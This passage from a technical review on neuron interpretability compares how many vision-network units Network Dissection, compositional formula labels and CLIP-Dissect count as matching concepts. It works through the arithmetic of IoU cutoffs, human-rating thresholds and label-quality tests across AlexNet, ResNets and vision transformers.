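| Three repeats with new starting weights | 50.0% | similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors |
| No dropout | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalization | 50.5% | significantly fewer detectors |

Dropout switches off random units at each step of training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. AlexNet uses it only in the fully connected layers, after conv5. Removing it still changed what the conv5 units respond to, which means the later layers influence the concepts that emerge in the earlier ones.

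During training, batch normalization subtracts each unit's average output over the current batch of images and divides the result by the output's spread. Bau and colleagues applied it to every convolutional layer, and the resulting network was the most accurate of the variants but the least interpretable.

Network Dissection's explanation is that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, evening out differences in scale between units, which may make it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. The effect would then resemble the paper's rotation experiment, in which mixing the units of a trained layer removed most of its unique detectors. The paper presents this explanation as an intuition and does not test it.

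The explanation has two problems. First, strict whitening also removes correlations between units, whereas batch normalization treats each unit separately. Second, the ReLU that follows still acts on each unit separately with batch normalization in place, and the work on symmetries found this to be a plausible reason for the axes to be special.

The ResNet results also show that batch normalization doesn't generally prevent units from matching concepts. ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalization throughout and have the most unique detectors of the five architectures. VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which don't use it in their original forms, have the fewest. Greater width could explain the number of unique detectors, but ResNet also has a higher share of object detectors than AlexNet on both datasets.

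The AlexNet result could still be correct for AlexNet. ResNet differs from AlexNet in depth, width and the connections between layers, and any of these might outweigh a harmful effect of batch normalization. ResNet might have a higher share without batch normalization. VGG-16 would allow a cleaner test, because trained versions with and without batch normalization are freely available and have the same layers and widths.

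### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned networks from ImageNet to Places365 and from Places365 to ImageNet, and compared each conv5 unit's label before and after. Of the 256 units, 139 (54.3%) kept their concept when going from ImageNet to Places365, and 135 (52.7%) kept it in the other direction.

These percentages are higher than the matched share in any AlexNet layer discussed so far, so they almost certainly include units whose best label scores below 0.04, too low to count as detectors. Such labels are less reliable, and some units may have switched between two concepts that they hardly match.

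For the 117 units that changed during the move from ImageNet to Places365, Zhou and colleagues looked for something that the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

One unit changed from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls, with "white" and "crystalline" as intermediate stages. Two other dog units came to match horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. In most cases, then, training on the new task put an existing visual pattern to a different use.

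If a unit can switch from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls because both are white, the label "white dog" may have described only the most common white, shaggy thing in its original training images. The label was accurate for the images that activated the unit most, but the unit responded to a less specific visual pattern.

When the ImageNet network was fine-tuned on Places365, the number of unique object detectors fell at first and then rose. A unit halfway between two concepts may match neither well enough to pass the cutoff, which would explain the dip. A network dissected partway through fine-tuning could therefore look less interpretable than it would before or after.

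### Pruning

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) tested whether pruning, which removes weights that a network doesn't need, changes the matched share in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Pruning might raise the share by leaving each unit with a clearer role, or lower it by making a smaller network pack several concepts into each unit.

Each pruning cycle removed 20% of the weights, reset the remaining ones to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. Because this removed individual weights rather than whole units, the last group of layers had 2,048 units at every stage. Any change in the number of detectors is therefore also a change in the share. The experiment had three runs, each with different starting weights, and used an IoU cutoff of 0.05, stricter than the usual 0.04.

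The numbers of detectors and unique detectors stayed about the same until eight rounds of pruning had left only 16.8% of the weights. After that, both began to decline, along with the network's accuracy. Object and scene concepts were more likely to disappear than simpler ones.

Many individual units changed even though the totals stayed stable. After ten rounds of pruning, which removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70% of those had the same concept. This means only about 56% of the original detectors still detected their original concept. It is unclear how much of this change is due to pruning, because the network also repeats almost all of its training after each round.

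Frankle and Bau point out that removing whole units might have a different result. If the removed units were mostly unmatched, the matched share would rise without any remaining unit becoming more interpretable.

Khan and colleagues found that pruning raised the percentage of interpretable units. They removed weights from a trained network, reset the rest to their initial values, and dissected the network without retraining it. Setting some weights to zero was enough to increase the percentage. However, they used the trained network to choose which weights to remove, so the pattern of zeros carries some information from training. This doesn't contradict Frankle and Bau, who dissected pruned networks only after retraining them. By then the unpruned network had reached the same level of interpretability.

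*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a result similar to Frankle and Bau's for a different kind of network, a vision transformer. In that study, pruning made the network's weights more modular, meaning that they fell into more clearly separated groups, but it did not make the computation more modular. Removing connections can make a network's weights more orderly without making its computation easier to understand.

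### Training against deliberate errors

An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a network to misclassify it. Adversarial training includes such images in the training set so that the network learns to resist them. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using Network Dissection to sort their units into Broden's categories.

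The adversarially trained network had more detectors for textures and other simple patterns and fewer for objects. So did a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed. A third network, trained first on those images and then on ordinary ImageNet, did not show this difference.

The result is surprising because both networks with fewer object detectors rely more on shape than an ordinary ResNet-50 does when they classify an image. We might expect a network that recognizes a bicycle by its outline to have more object detectors. This may be because these networks build shapes out of many simple units, with no single unit covering the whole object. Because Broden has no category for shapes, those units would mostly get texture labels. A texture label therefore isn't good evidence that a unit responds to texture. In the same work, an AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled"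 scored 18 for shape and 22 for texture, so it was about equally sensitive to both.

### Vision transformers and other recent networks

No published matched share for a vision transformer appears to be comparable with AlexNet's 39%. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which it updates at each layer using information from other patches. It has no convolutional units, so Network Dissection can't be applied to it directly.

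*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple workaround. Each number in the list has one value per patch, and arranging those values by patch position gives a two-dimensional map like a convolutional unit's. A common design divides the image into 14 by 14 patches, so the map is about as detailed as the 13-by-13 maps of AlexNet's conv5. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, including the Broden images and concepts. The paper uses this method to compare the variety of labels from Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on three networks, not to measure the share of units that pass an IoU cutoff.

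Even with such a share, a comparison with AlexNet would need care. A patch in a transformer can receive information from anywhere in the image, so a value at one patch may describe something elsewhere. If a unit responds to dogs but its high values are on background patches, its IoU for "dog" will be low. The values passed between a transformer's layers also don't go through a ReLU. In convolutional networks without a ReLU, single units matched concepts no better than random mixtures of units did, so a share for a vision transformer would need a rotation test alongside it.

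Other recent work compares the kinds of concept that networks contain. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the units of vision transformers layer by layer with CLIP-Dissect and keeps only labels above a similarity threshold. It counts the different concepts in each layer and the units in each category, so ten units labelled "blue" count as one concept but ten colour units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) groups units in a similar way and finds that a ResNet50v2 has more units for whole animals and fewer for animal parts than a ResNet50. It discards units with an alignment score below 0.025, but this score is not an IoU, so the cutoff cannot be compared directly with the IoU threshold of 0.04.

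## What happens when a unit may match a combination of concepts?

Nearly every unit passes the 0.04 cutoff if it may match a combination of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas list scores for units 0 to 39 in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18, without picking out good examples. Of these 40 units, 26 (65%) score above 0.04 with single concepts, and 38 (95%) do with up to three. The difference comes only from the labels, since the network, images and activation masks are the same in both counts.

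### How to build a formula

Mu and Andreas wanted to know whether a unit that responds to several things has learned a pattern they share or just responds to unrelated things. A single word can't show this, so they label each unit with a logical formula, which they call a compositional explanation. Like a single concept, a formula picks out certain pixels in every image:

- "water OR river" covers every pixel with either label.
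- "bed AND bedroom" covers only the beds in photographs of bedrooms.
- "water AND NOT blue" covers the water that isn't blue.

The rest of Network Dissection stays the same, except that the IoU now compares the mask with the formula's pixels.

There are far too many possible formulas to score one by one, so Mu and Andreas use beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
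2. Join each of these ten to every concept in the list, using each operator in turn. This gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum length, then report the best formula found.

Their main example is unit 106, the sports-ground unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring":

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| bullring | 0.05 |
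| bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court | 0.12 |
| the same, plus five more baseball, tennis and badminton terms, AND NOT football field AND NOT railing | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement comes from the earlier terms. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) reports an intermediate score of 0.157 for the same unit, so the final terms add only about 0.01.

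The mean IoU over all 512 units rises from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Mu and Andreas found little further gain from longer formulas.

Formulas also make almost every label unique. With single concepts, each label applies to 2.6 units on average, and 15 units share the label "pool table". With formulas of three concepts, 97% of the labels occur only once, and with ten concepts, all of them do. Mu and Andreas see this as evidence that units are more specialized than Network Dissection suggests. But "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as two different labels, although units with these labels probably respond to much the same things. The number of unique detectors is therefore not a useful measure when formulas are allowed.

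A formula still describes only whether an activation is high enough to be in the mask. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) instead uses weighted sums of concepts, which can describe how strongly a unit responds.

### How many combinations make sense?

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units together with their formulas of up to ten concepts. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

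| Judgement | Units | Share of the sample | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visual pattern, described by related words | 50 | 39% | towers |
| One visual pattern, described by unrelated words | 28 | 22% | vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | 8% | water that isn't blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | gyms and windmills |

(The 39% in this table matches the figure for AlexNet only by coincidence.)

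The 31% figure measures polysemanticity more directly than any matched share does, because someone looked at each unit and checked whether its responses belonged together. But it covers only the strongest activations, whereas the 85% from La Rosa and colleagues covers the full range.

The 31% is also uncertain. With 128 units, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 23% to 39%. Mu and Andreas made the judgements themselves and don't report how often two people agreed. Their published examples show how much a judgement depends on whether the judge sees a common pattern. Unit 36's formula includes ships, lighthouses, roller coasters and water towers, and they call it meaningful because these are all "complex white structures". Unit 10's formula combines highways, cultivated fields and mountain roads, and they call it polysemantic, although someone else might see a single type of landscape.

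Mu and Andreas judged units by the images as well as the formulas. They describe unit 24 as responding to "beds/fireplaces/other", but its formula doesn't mention beds, so they must have seen them in the images. Images can also reveal a pattern that isn't clear from the formula. The best single concept for unit 32 is "red", but its three-concept formula mentions fire stations, bullrings and boxing rings. Mu and Andreas recognized that the unit responds to red things.

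For 37 of the 40 units in their list, their verdicts compare with the usual cutoff as follows:

| Verdict | Best single concept above 0.04 | Best single concept below 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 17 | 7 |
| Polysemantic | 7 | 6 |

If a match means that a unit has one meaning, the cutoff and the human judgement differ on 14 of the 37 units. Of the 24 units that Network Dissection would count as detectors, seven (29%) are polysemantic according to Mu and Andreas. One of them is unit 31, which matches "pool table" with an IoU of 0.106, the second-highest single-concept score in the list. Polysemantic units are more common below the cutoff (6 of 13), but with so few units the difference could be due to chance.

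This means no IoU cutoff can reproduce the 31%, and we cannot find the share of polysemantic units by subtracting the matched share from 100%.

### Why longer formulas score higher

A longer formula can score higher even when its concepts have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that a unit's mask covers 100 pixels and that two concepts, such as "windmill" and "closet", cover 500 pixels each, with no pixels in common. Each concept overlaps the mask by 22 pixels. Either concept alone scores

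$$\frac{22}{100 + 500 - 22} = \frac{22}{578} = 0.038$$

which is below the cutoff. The formula "windmill OR closet" scores

$$\frac{44}{100 + 1000 - 44} = \frac{44}{1056} = 0.042$$

which is above it. The unit hasn't changed, and its two meanings are as unrelated as before.

The score rises because the mask counts only once in the union. Let *I* be the number of pixels that the mask shares with the current formula and *U* the number in their union, so that the IoU is *I/U*. Joining another concept with OR adds *i* new pixels inside the mask and *e* new pixels outside it. The pixels inside the mask were already part of the union, so the union grows only by *e*. The new score is higher if

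$$\frac{I+i}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

In the example, *i/e* is 22/478, or 0.046, which is higher than the current score of 0.038. The condition does not depend on whether the concepts are related.

The condition is easy to meet when the score is low. If the current IoU is *J*, adding a concept raises it whenever more than *J*/(1 + *J*) of the added pixels fall inside the mask. At the average single-concept score of 0.059, this threshold is 5.6%, so a concept can improve the formula even if the unit isn't strongly active on 94% of the pixels it adds. But 5.6% is eleven times what we would expect from an unrelated mask, so the added concepts usually have some real connection with the unit's responses. They may be a second meaning, the usual background of the first concept, or something that looks similar to it.

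For AND NOT, the condition is reversed, so removing *i* pixels inside the mask and *e* outside it raises the score if *i/e* is lower than *I/U*. This is why many formulas end with exclusions such as "AND NOT sky", which remove areas where the unit rarely responds.

Formulas can even turn a very unselective unit into a match. Suppose that the unit's mask falls equally on 20 unrelated kinds of object, each of which covers as many pixels as the mask. A formula that joins *n* of them with OR scores *n*/(20 + 19*n*). One kind of object gives 0.026, three give 0.039 and four give 0.042, so a unit with 20 unrelated meanings would count as matched once the formula includes four of them.

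La Rosa and Gilpin write that the highest achievable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be any length. In practice it would stay below 1, because no formula can separate two pixels with identical labels.

The experiments agree with the algebra. Makinwa and colleagues compared the best single concept with the best formula of up to three concepts in four networks trained on Places365. The formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of units in every network. La Rosa and colleagues call the increase a "degenerate effect" of length, and their measurements for the same two kinds of label support them:

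| Network | Label | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | single concept | 0.05 | 14% | 15% |
| ResNet-18 | up to three concepts | 0.08 | 15% | 18% |
| AlexNet | single concept | 0.03 | 15% | 13% |
| AlexNet | up to three concepts | 0.05 | 14% | 11% |

In AlexNet, average IoU rises although average precision and recall both fall. This is possible because a unit's IoU depends mainly on the lower of its precision and recall. A single concept is often much larger or smaller than the mask, which makes one value high and the other very low. A formula can add or remove areas to bring the two closer together. The figures vary less between units with formulas than with single concepts, which fits this explanation.

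Makinwa and colleagues propose a different measure, Detection Accuracy, which is the share of images containing the label in which the unit's mask overlaps the labelled area at all. By this measure, single concepts score higher than three-concept formulas for 56% of the ResNet-18 units and 38% of the AlexNet units. They also use it to decide when to stop extending a formula, and 245 of the 512 ResNet-18 units (48%) then keep a single concept.

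Detection Accuracy, however, has the opposite bias. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the score for "A OR B" is a weighted average of their separate scores, so it can't be higher than the better one. The measure also ignores how the unit responds to images without the label. A unit that responds to every windmill and to many other things would get a perfect score for "windmill". The 48% therefore doesn't estimate how many units respond to a single concept.

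The formulas are still useful for predicting the network's behavior. Mu and Andreas found that the network was somewhat more accurate on inputs that activated units with a high formula IoU (a correlation of 0.31), and the correlation grew with formula length. They also used formulas to predict mistakes. One unit that contributes strongly to the answer "clean room" has igloos in its formula. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The unit's odd response to igloos therefore affected the network's answer. Adding the igloo didn't have this effect on the other networks they tried, which suggests that the combination is peculiar to this ResNet-18.

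Formula matches and single-concept matches should be counted separately. Unit 4 in Mu and Andreas's list scores 0.025 for "courthouse" and 0.049 for "courthouse OR throne room OR ballroom", and they judged it polysemantic. Counting it as matched would put it alongside the AlexNet detectors, which had to reach 0.04 with one concept. Of the 13 units they list as polysemantic, 11 pass the cutoff with three concepts. Any share based on formulas should be reported with the maximum formula length and its own baseline from an untrained network, using formulas of the same length.

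### Does beam search miss better formulas?

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. For example, "table" may be a poor label for a unit that responds only to tables in dining rooms, since most tables are elsewhere. If "table" isn't among the best single concepts, the search drops it and may never try "table AND dining room".

La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring formula up to a given length. For each concept, it counts the labelled pixels inside and outside the mask, keeping pixels with one label separate from pixels with several. From these counts it calculates the highest score that any extension of a formula could reach. If that score is lower than one already known to be achievable, the algorithm discards the formula and all its extensions.

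For example, AND and AND NOT can't add pixels to a formula, and the union always includes the whole mask. A formula that overlaps 5% of the mask therefore can't score above 0.05, however many concepts we add with those two operators. If another formula already scores 0.06, we can skip all of these extensions.

With Broden's concepts, the algorithm had to calculate exact scores for only 47 formulas per ResNet-18 unit on average, after estimating the scores of more than 100 million. This took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search on the same computer.

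La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with a beam search that keeps five candidates at each step. Both methods used formulas of up to three concepts:

| Network | Units with a different formula | Their mean IoU, beam search | Their mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

So beam search often misses the best formula, but usually not by much. Optimal search would raise the layer's mean IoU by about 0.001 or less, whereas Mu and Andreas's mean rose by 0.040 when they went from single concepts to formulas of up to ten concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin also print 27 pairs of formulas, nine for each network, and the better formula never moves a unit across the 0.04 cutoff. Elsewhere they give an example that goes from 0.036 to 0.040, so a few units could cross the cutoff.

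Mu and Andreas kept ten candidates instead of five, so their search probably misses fewer formulas. For unit 39, they found the best formula, "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", which La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search missed. But ten candidates aren't always enough. For unit 30, their best formula of up to ten concepts scores 0.089, while the optimal search reaches 0.100 with the three-concept formula "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior". Nobody has repeated the ten-concept experiment with the optimal search, so the mean of 0.099 may be slightly too low.

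The effect on the 69% and 31% is harder to predict because, as La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge, very different formulas can have similar scores. For unit 41, beam search finds "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", with an IoU of 0.0687. The optimal formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", with 0.0691. A reader might guess from the first formula that the unit responds to raw meat and things that look like it, and from the second that it has two unrelated meanings. Finding the optimal formula doesn't solve this problem, since a difference of 0.0004 is little reason to prefer one account of what the unit does.

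## What share do CLIP-based labelling methods report?

CLIP-Dissect, which needs no pixel labels, reports that 69.7% of units are interpretable in one network and 77.8% in another. These shares are almost twice the 39% that Network Dissection finds in the Places205 AlexNet, but the two methods count different things. The human ratings behind CLIP-Dissect's figures also imply lower shares than the published ones.

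### From images and words to a label

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on pictures and their captions. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and the two lists are similar when the text fits the picture.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use these similarities in place of Broden's pixel labels. Their method takes any collection of images, labelled or not, and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It labels a unit *k* in four steps:

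1. Pass every image and every word through CLIP and compute the similarity of each pair. This gives a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each word.
2. Pass the same images through the network under study and average the unit's activation map over all its positions. Each image then has a single activation value.
3. Score every word by how well it fits the images that activate the unit most, compared with how well it fits the images that activate the layer's units in general.
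4. Give the unit the word with the highest score.

Oikarinen and Weng call the score in step 3 SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. It uses $p(t \mid x)$, the probability that CLIP gives to word *t* for image *x* when it has to choose one word from the list. It also uses a weight, $w_k(x)$, for how likely image *x* is to show what the unit detects. The weight falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and it is 0 for all other images. The fit between the unit and a word is

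$$F_k(t) = \prod_x \left[1 - w_k(x)\,\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

and the score compares this fit with the average over the *n* units in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoftWPMI}_k(t) = \log \frac{F_k(t)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} F_j(t)}$$

Only the top 100 images affect a word's fit, because every other image has a weight of 0 and multiplies the fit by 1. If CLIP gives the word almost no probability for an image, that image multiplies the fit by about 0.002 if it ranks first and by about 0.03 if it ranks hundredth. A word's fit therefore falls most when the word doesn't suit the highest-ranked images.

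Dividing by the average lowers the score of words that would suit any unit's images, such as "photo". It also makes a unit's score depend on the other units in its layer. If every unit in a layer responded to dogs in the same way, "dog" would score 0 for each of them, whereas Network Dissection could count them all as dog detectors.

Accuracy depends heavily on the score used to match units to words. Oikarinen and Weng tested several scores on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the right label for each unit is its class name. With the class names as the word list, SoftWPMI labelled 95% of units correctly and plain cosine similarity labelled 16% correctly. They also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on the output units of a Places365 network, using Broden's images and concepts for both. Among units whose class name is in Broden, CLIP-Dissect labelled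 58% correctly and Network Dissection 44%. Output units are an easy case because each is trained to respond to exactly one class.

Step 4 always produces a label, even if no word fits the unit well. For example, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "music", although human annotators had found no clear concept for it. The method therefore gives a share of matched units only if someone sets a minimum for the best score.

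Averaging the activation map in step 2 also discards where in the image a unit fires, so CLIP-Dissect can identify which pictures activate the unit but not which part of them it responds to. In the early layers of the same ResNet-152, it labelled a unit "zebra" that probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" that probably responds to blue. It missed a unit that fires on white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng name the loss of spatial information as the method's main limitation compared with earlier work.

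### How human ratings set the cutoff

Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators rate the labels of 50 random units in each of five layers of two networks, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The evaluators saw the ten images that activated each unit most and answered whether the label matched them. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. "Maybe" covered labels that fitted about half of the images, or that fitted most of them but were too general or slightly off.

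| | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 | 0.636 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 | 0.674 |

The mean rating over all 500 units was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng describe this as a good match for 65.5% of the neurons, but the mean doesn't show how many units matched well. It would be the same if the evaluators had answered "yes" for 31% of the units and "maybe" for the rest. The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, and one answered "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%.

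Oikarinen and Weng then found that 0.16 was the lowest SoftWPMI cutoff at which the units above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. They call a unit interpretable if its best word scores above this cutoff, which gives shares of 69.7% for the ResNet-18 and 77.8% for the ResNet-50. They conclude that about 20% to 30% of units have no simple explanation.

Tying the cutoff to human judgement improves on the IoU cutoff of 0.04, which has no such basis. But the target of 0.75 is a choice, and a higher target would have produced lower shares. Because the target is an average, a quarter of the "interpretable" units could have completely wrong labels. The cutoff also isn't demanding. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 0.16 means that the word's fit with the unit is 1.17 times its average fit with the units in the layer.

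### The ratings imply a lower share

The units at or below the cutoff had an average rating of 0.5257. Together with the other two averages, this shows what share of the rated units can have passed. If that share is *s*, then

$$0.75\,s + 0.5257\,(1 - s) = 0.655 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{0.1293}{0.2243} \approx 0.58$$

So about 58% of the rated units passed, or slightly fewer if the passing units averaged more than 0.75. The published shares average about 74%. If 74% of the rated units had passed, the mean rating would have been 0.69 rather than 0.655. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 percentage points in a sample of 500 units.

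Unequal layer sizes could in principle explain it. The rated sample has 50 units from every layer, but layer4 contains half of the ResNet-18's 1,024 units in these layers and 2,048 of the ResNet-50's 3,904. A high pass rate in layer4 would raise the share for a whole network much more than the share for the sample. But the difference would have to be extreme. If only layer4 differed from the rest, about 99% of its units would have to pass, compared with only 47% of the others.

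The ratings give little reason to expect this. The evaluators rated layer4's labels 0.695 in both networks, not far above the overall mean. Weighting each layer by its size lowers the mean slightly, from 0.636 to 0.619 for the ResNet-18 and from 0.674 to 0.662 for the ResNet-50. Ratings and scores can diverge, though. A colour word may be an excellent label for a conv1 unit and still score low because it also suits many other units in the layer. The published shares may also cover different layers, images or words from the rated sample. The pass rate for each layer would settle the question, but Oikarinen and Weng don't report it. For now, the ratings support a figure of 58%, for a sample in which every layer counts equally.

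The word "uninterpretable" is also too strong for the units that failed. Their average rating of 0.5257 is slightly better than "maybe" and only 0.22 below the average of the units that passed. Many presumably had a label that was too general or fitted half of the images.

Some of that 0.5257 may reflect generous rating. In a later test, Oikarinen and Weng asked crowd workers to rate labels from 1 to 5, with three raters per unit and up to 200 units per layer. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57, while words picked at random from the list, tested on ten units per layer, still averaged 2.61. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings are 0.64 and 0.40. The two original evaluators may have been stricter than crowd workers, but they weren't tested with random labels.

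### Why these shares can't stand beside the 39%

CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection use different vocabularies. CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 words includes many that no one could outline in an image. In one test on a ResNet-50, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* found "fostering" and "bibliographic" among CLIP-Dissect's labels. As with Broden, a longer list gives a unit more chances to match by accident. With CLIP-Dissect, it also changes the scores, because the probabilities for each image must add up to 1 over more words. A cutoff of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for different lists.

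Network Dissection compares pixels across the whole dataset, whereas CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, and only the 100 that activate the unit most. When the probe dataset combines Broden with the ImageNet validation images, as in much of Oikarinen and Weng's work, those 100 are about 0.1% of roughly 113,000 images. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools could easily fail with Network Dissection but pass as "stool" with CLIP-Dissect, because its top images would all show stools.

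CLIP-Dissect can label a unit without pictures of the concept. Oikarinen and Weng used it on an ImageNet network with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs that contains no dogs. It still gave the right breed for 46 of the 118 output units that detect dog breeds, based on pictures of other things that resembled those breeds. The IoU for each of those labels would be zero. A label may therefore name something that appears in none of the images used to choose it.

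Finally, Oikarinen and Weng set their cutoff using ratings of top images, while Network Dissection's 0.04 is a convention for overlap. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same layer, with the cutoffs chosen so that human raters rated the remaining labels equally highly. CLIP-Dissect's shares also need the same baseline as Network Dissection's, a network with random weights, but Oikarinen and Weng don't report one.

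Two methods based on CLIP can give very different shares. FALCON describes what a unit's strongest images have in common and drops whatever also applies to similar images that barely activate it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable. That is far below CLIP-Dissect's 78% and also below Network Dissection's 39%. FALCON's stricter definition of "explainable" probably accounts for much of the difference from CLIP-Dissect.

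### Do units respond to what their labels name?

A share of labelled units is only as reliable as the labels. *CoSy* tests a label by giving it to an image generator and showing the resulting pictures to the network. Its main measure is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph, which should be high if the label is right. For output units, the correct class names scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random class names scored 0.44 to 0.49.

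For hidden units close to the output, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored between 0.78 and 0.95 on average, depending on the network. INVERT, which picks the label with the best AUC on real images, did about as well. MILAN, which writes free descriptions of a unit's top images, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, little better than random. The test may be unfair to MILAN, because an image generator can hardly draw descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". In a ResNet-18, all the methods generally scored lower in earlier layers.

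Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with 100 units in each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84, scoring 0.87 to 0.90 on the ResNets and about 0.75 on the two vision transformers. Describe-and-Dissect, which captions cropped parts of the top images and has a language model summarize the captions, averaged 0.76. A software bug affected its results on the transformers, and its average without those two networks was 0.83. Their own method, LINE, reached 0.95, but it searches for labels with the same image generator that the test uses. With a different generator, its score dropped but was still the highest.

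An average of 0.84 is far above chance, so most of CLIP-Dissect's labels are related to what the unit responds to, but they aren't necessarily accurate. Bouanani and colleagues used generated pictures to compare labels for 200 strongly active units per network. Pictures of CLIP-Dissect's labels produced on average 31% of a unit's maximum activation in a ResNet-50 and 36% in a ResNet-101. One ResNet-101 unit fires on natural scenes with several trees. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dolmen", a kind of prehistoric tomb, but pictures of dolmens produced only 2% of its maximum activation, compared with 25% for pictures of a "natural forest setting".

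Such mistakes often happen because two things tend to appear together. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit for cartons that a labelling method may call "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons. They also found a spider-web feature that several methods labelled as a spider. That feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a layer's activations into simpler parts, rather than from a single unit. Their remedy resembles FALCON's. For each top image, they find a similar one that hardly activates the unit and remove what the two have in common before choosing a label. This improved the results only modestly, with the average activation in the ResNet-50 rising from 31% to 34% of the maximum.

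### What the tests can't detect

Testing a label on generated pictures of its concept doesn't show whether the unit also responds to other concepts, which matters when counting single-concept units. If a unit responds equally to dogs and cars but is labelled "dog", pictures of dogs will activate it strongly. The label will get an excellent score, and the test won't reveal the response to cars.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used two tests to check 18 measures of label quality for this kind of problem. Both tests started with a correct concept and the list of images that contain it. The missing labels test deleted a random half of the list, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test added random images until the list was twice as long, which makes the concept too broad. A measure passed only if it gave the altered concept a lower score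 for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real networks and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

| Measure | Score falls when labels are missing | Score falls when labels are added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only the top images | 99% | 0% | fails |
| AUC as in *CoSy* | 53% | nearly 100% | fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | fails |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | borderline |
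| IoU | 94% | nearly 100% | passes |
| Correlation | 99% | nearly 100% | passes |

(The percentages are shares of units in real networks.)

Rating a label against a unit's top images doesn't test whether the label is too broad. If a unit responds to dogs and cats but not to bears, monkeys or flamingos, its top images all show pets, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect rating. Only images that don't activate the unit could show that "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen and Weng used ratings of top images to set their cutoff, so a unit can count as interpretable with a label that covers far more than it responds to.

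CLIP-Dissect's score, SoftWPMI, derives from a simpler score, WPMI. WPMI passed only with some settings, so SoftWPMI may share the weakness. IoU passed both tests, which is a point in favour of Network Dissection. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. The tests also don't show where the cutoff should be.

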